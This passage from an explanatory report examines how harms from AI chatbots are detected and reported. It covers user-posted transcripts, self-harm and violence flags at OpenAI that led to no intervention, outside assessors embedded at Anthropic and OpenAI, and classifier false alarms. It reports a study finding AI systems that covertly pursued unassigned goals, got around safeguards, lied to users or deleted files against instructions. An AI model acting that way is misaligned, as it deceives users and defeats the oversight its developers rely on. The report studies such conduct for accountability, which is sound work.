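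None of these methods covers people who run an open model on their own computers, because the developer receives no conversations, complaints or ratings from them. Someone who wants to make fake nudes or fraudulent messages has good reason to choose such a model, so victims of deliberate abuse may be among those company monitoring misses most often.

#### Transcripts that users post themselves

Outsiders can see some conversations without a company's help because users post them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected more than 183,000 transcripts from X to look for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users had not given them. They searched for posts with screenshots or links to shared chats, scored the evidence in each and removed duplicates. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including some in which AI systems got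 around safeguards or lied to users.

Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. If greater public interest alone explained the rise in incidents, the two should have grown at a similar rate. This is only a rough check, since users might have become better at recognising the behaviour or more inclined to post proof of it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many professional users of AI and people interested in AI safety post there. These users are good at spotting a coding agent that deletes files against instructions. The method would be much less useful for finding harm to suicidal users, who seldom publish their chats, and it can't find anyone harmed by a system they never see.

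### Flags that led to no rescue

Detecting that a person is at risk helps only if someone acts on it. The best-known example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

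If the allegation is right, the harm had passed the detection stage of the reporting funnel and was recorded on OpenAI's servers. It went no further through the funnel until his father opened the phone after his death. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but might refer cases in which a user threatened other people. It has since made changes. The plans Axios reported a week later included letting users name a trusted contact and strengthening protections for teenagers.

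In the second case, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025 after its systems and staff found signs of violent intent. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI confirmed this sequence of events after the shooting and later said that it would refer such an account to the police under its revised rules.

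The people who died at Tumbler Ridge had no way of knowing about the conversations, so they could not have reported them to OpenAI. A referral to the police might not have saved them either, because eight months before the attack the police might have found too little to act on.

Both cases became public because somebody died. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar flags led to a timely response, how many were false alarms, or how many preceded a harm that never reached the news.

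### What outside assessors may see

Independent experts with access to a company's records could answer some of these questions. In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

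A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of two of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
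| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| What they may examine | Broad internal information | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts from training and testing | Training, testing and use inside OpenAI, within agreed limits |
| Main subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Whether models try to undermine human control |
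| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work |

An assessor with the right to publish may still be unable to share much of its evidence. The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the material could help competing developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

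OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings unredacted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

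For low-visibility victims, what the assessments cover matters more than what is redacted. OpenAI says the assessors will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so some assessors may look at how the company detects misuse. But neither Transluce nor Apollo Research mentions complaints from the public or ordinary users' conversations. They are mainly checking whether the models are trustworthy, which could prevent harm to many people but won't reveal who has already been harmed.

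An assessor with broader access could ask clinicians to judge a random sample of conversations, including some that no classifier had flagged. This would show what share of people in crisis the classifiers find in each language with a large enough sample. A second sample, drawn from flagged conversations, could show how many a person reviewed and how soon. Neither sample would require publishing users' words or trade secrets.

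Insurers might eventually provide another source of data. Trout and colleagues want them to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with policyholders' private records. It would include some harms that companies settled quietly, but only if someone had made a claim or the policyholder had recorded a loss.

### Do conspicuous cases dominate?

If publicity determines which harms are recorded, the databases should contain mostly dramatic cases even when quieter ones are far more common. The self-harm comparison fits this. Most individual cases in AIID are the kind that reach a newspaper or a court, while most conversations in the estimate left no public trace. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the dramatic cases are also the most serious.

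Company data can correct for incident reports' dependence on publicity, since a classifier scores a message the same way whether its sender is famous or unknown. But publicity may still influence which problems a company measures and what it discloses. OpenAI published an account of how its safeguards fail on the day the Raine family sued, and figures on suicidal users two months later. It already had safety measures for suicide and self-harm before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit may well have affected how much it told the public.

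The Tumbler Ridge case is partial evidence that companies notice some problems before they become public. OpenAI's staff found and discussed the user's account eight months before the user was publicly known, but the company changed its rules for contacting the police only after the killings.

### False alarms without false reporters

Copyright records and test complaints suggested that easy, unchecked reporting would produce many mistaken or dishonest reports. Classifiers avoid dishonest reports because they don't rely on complaints, but they still make mistakes. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of rare conversations, much as a screening test for a rare disease flags many healthy people.

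Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million users are in danger, and that a classifier detects 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It flags about 1,090 people, of whom about 1,000 are in no danger. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 99.9 per cent of users correctly.

Human review helps, but reviewers do not always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its chatbot's replies in mental health conversations, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some apparent classifier errors may be cases on which two clinicians would also disagree.

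The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. A wrongly flagged user who gets a more careful reply or a crisis line number loses very little, but one who gets a visit from the police could be frightened or hurt, and may never confide in anyone again. A company can therefore set a low threshold for changing the chatbot's reply and a much higher one for calling the police, with human review in between. Even the high threshold would create a lot of work for OpenAI. If one in 1,000 of the nearly 1.3 million people flagged each week needed urgent attention, its staff would have about 180 cases a day.
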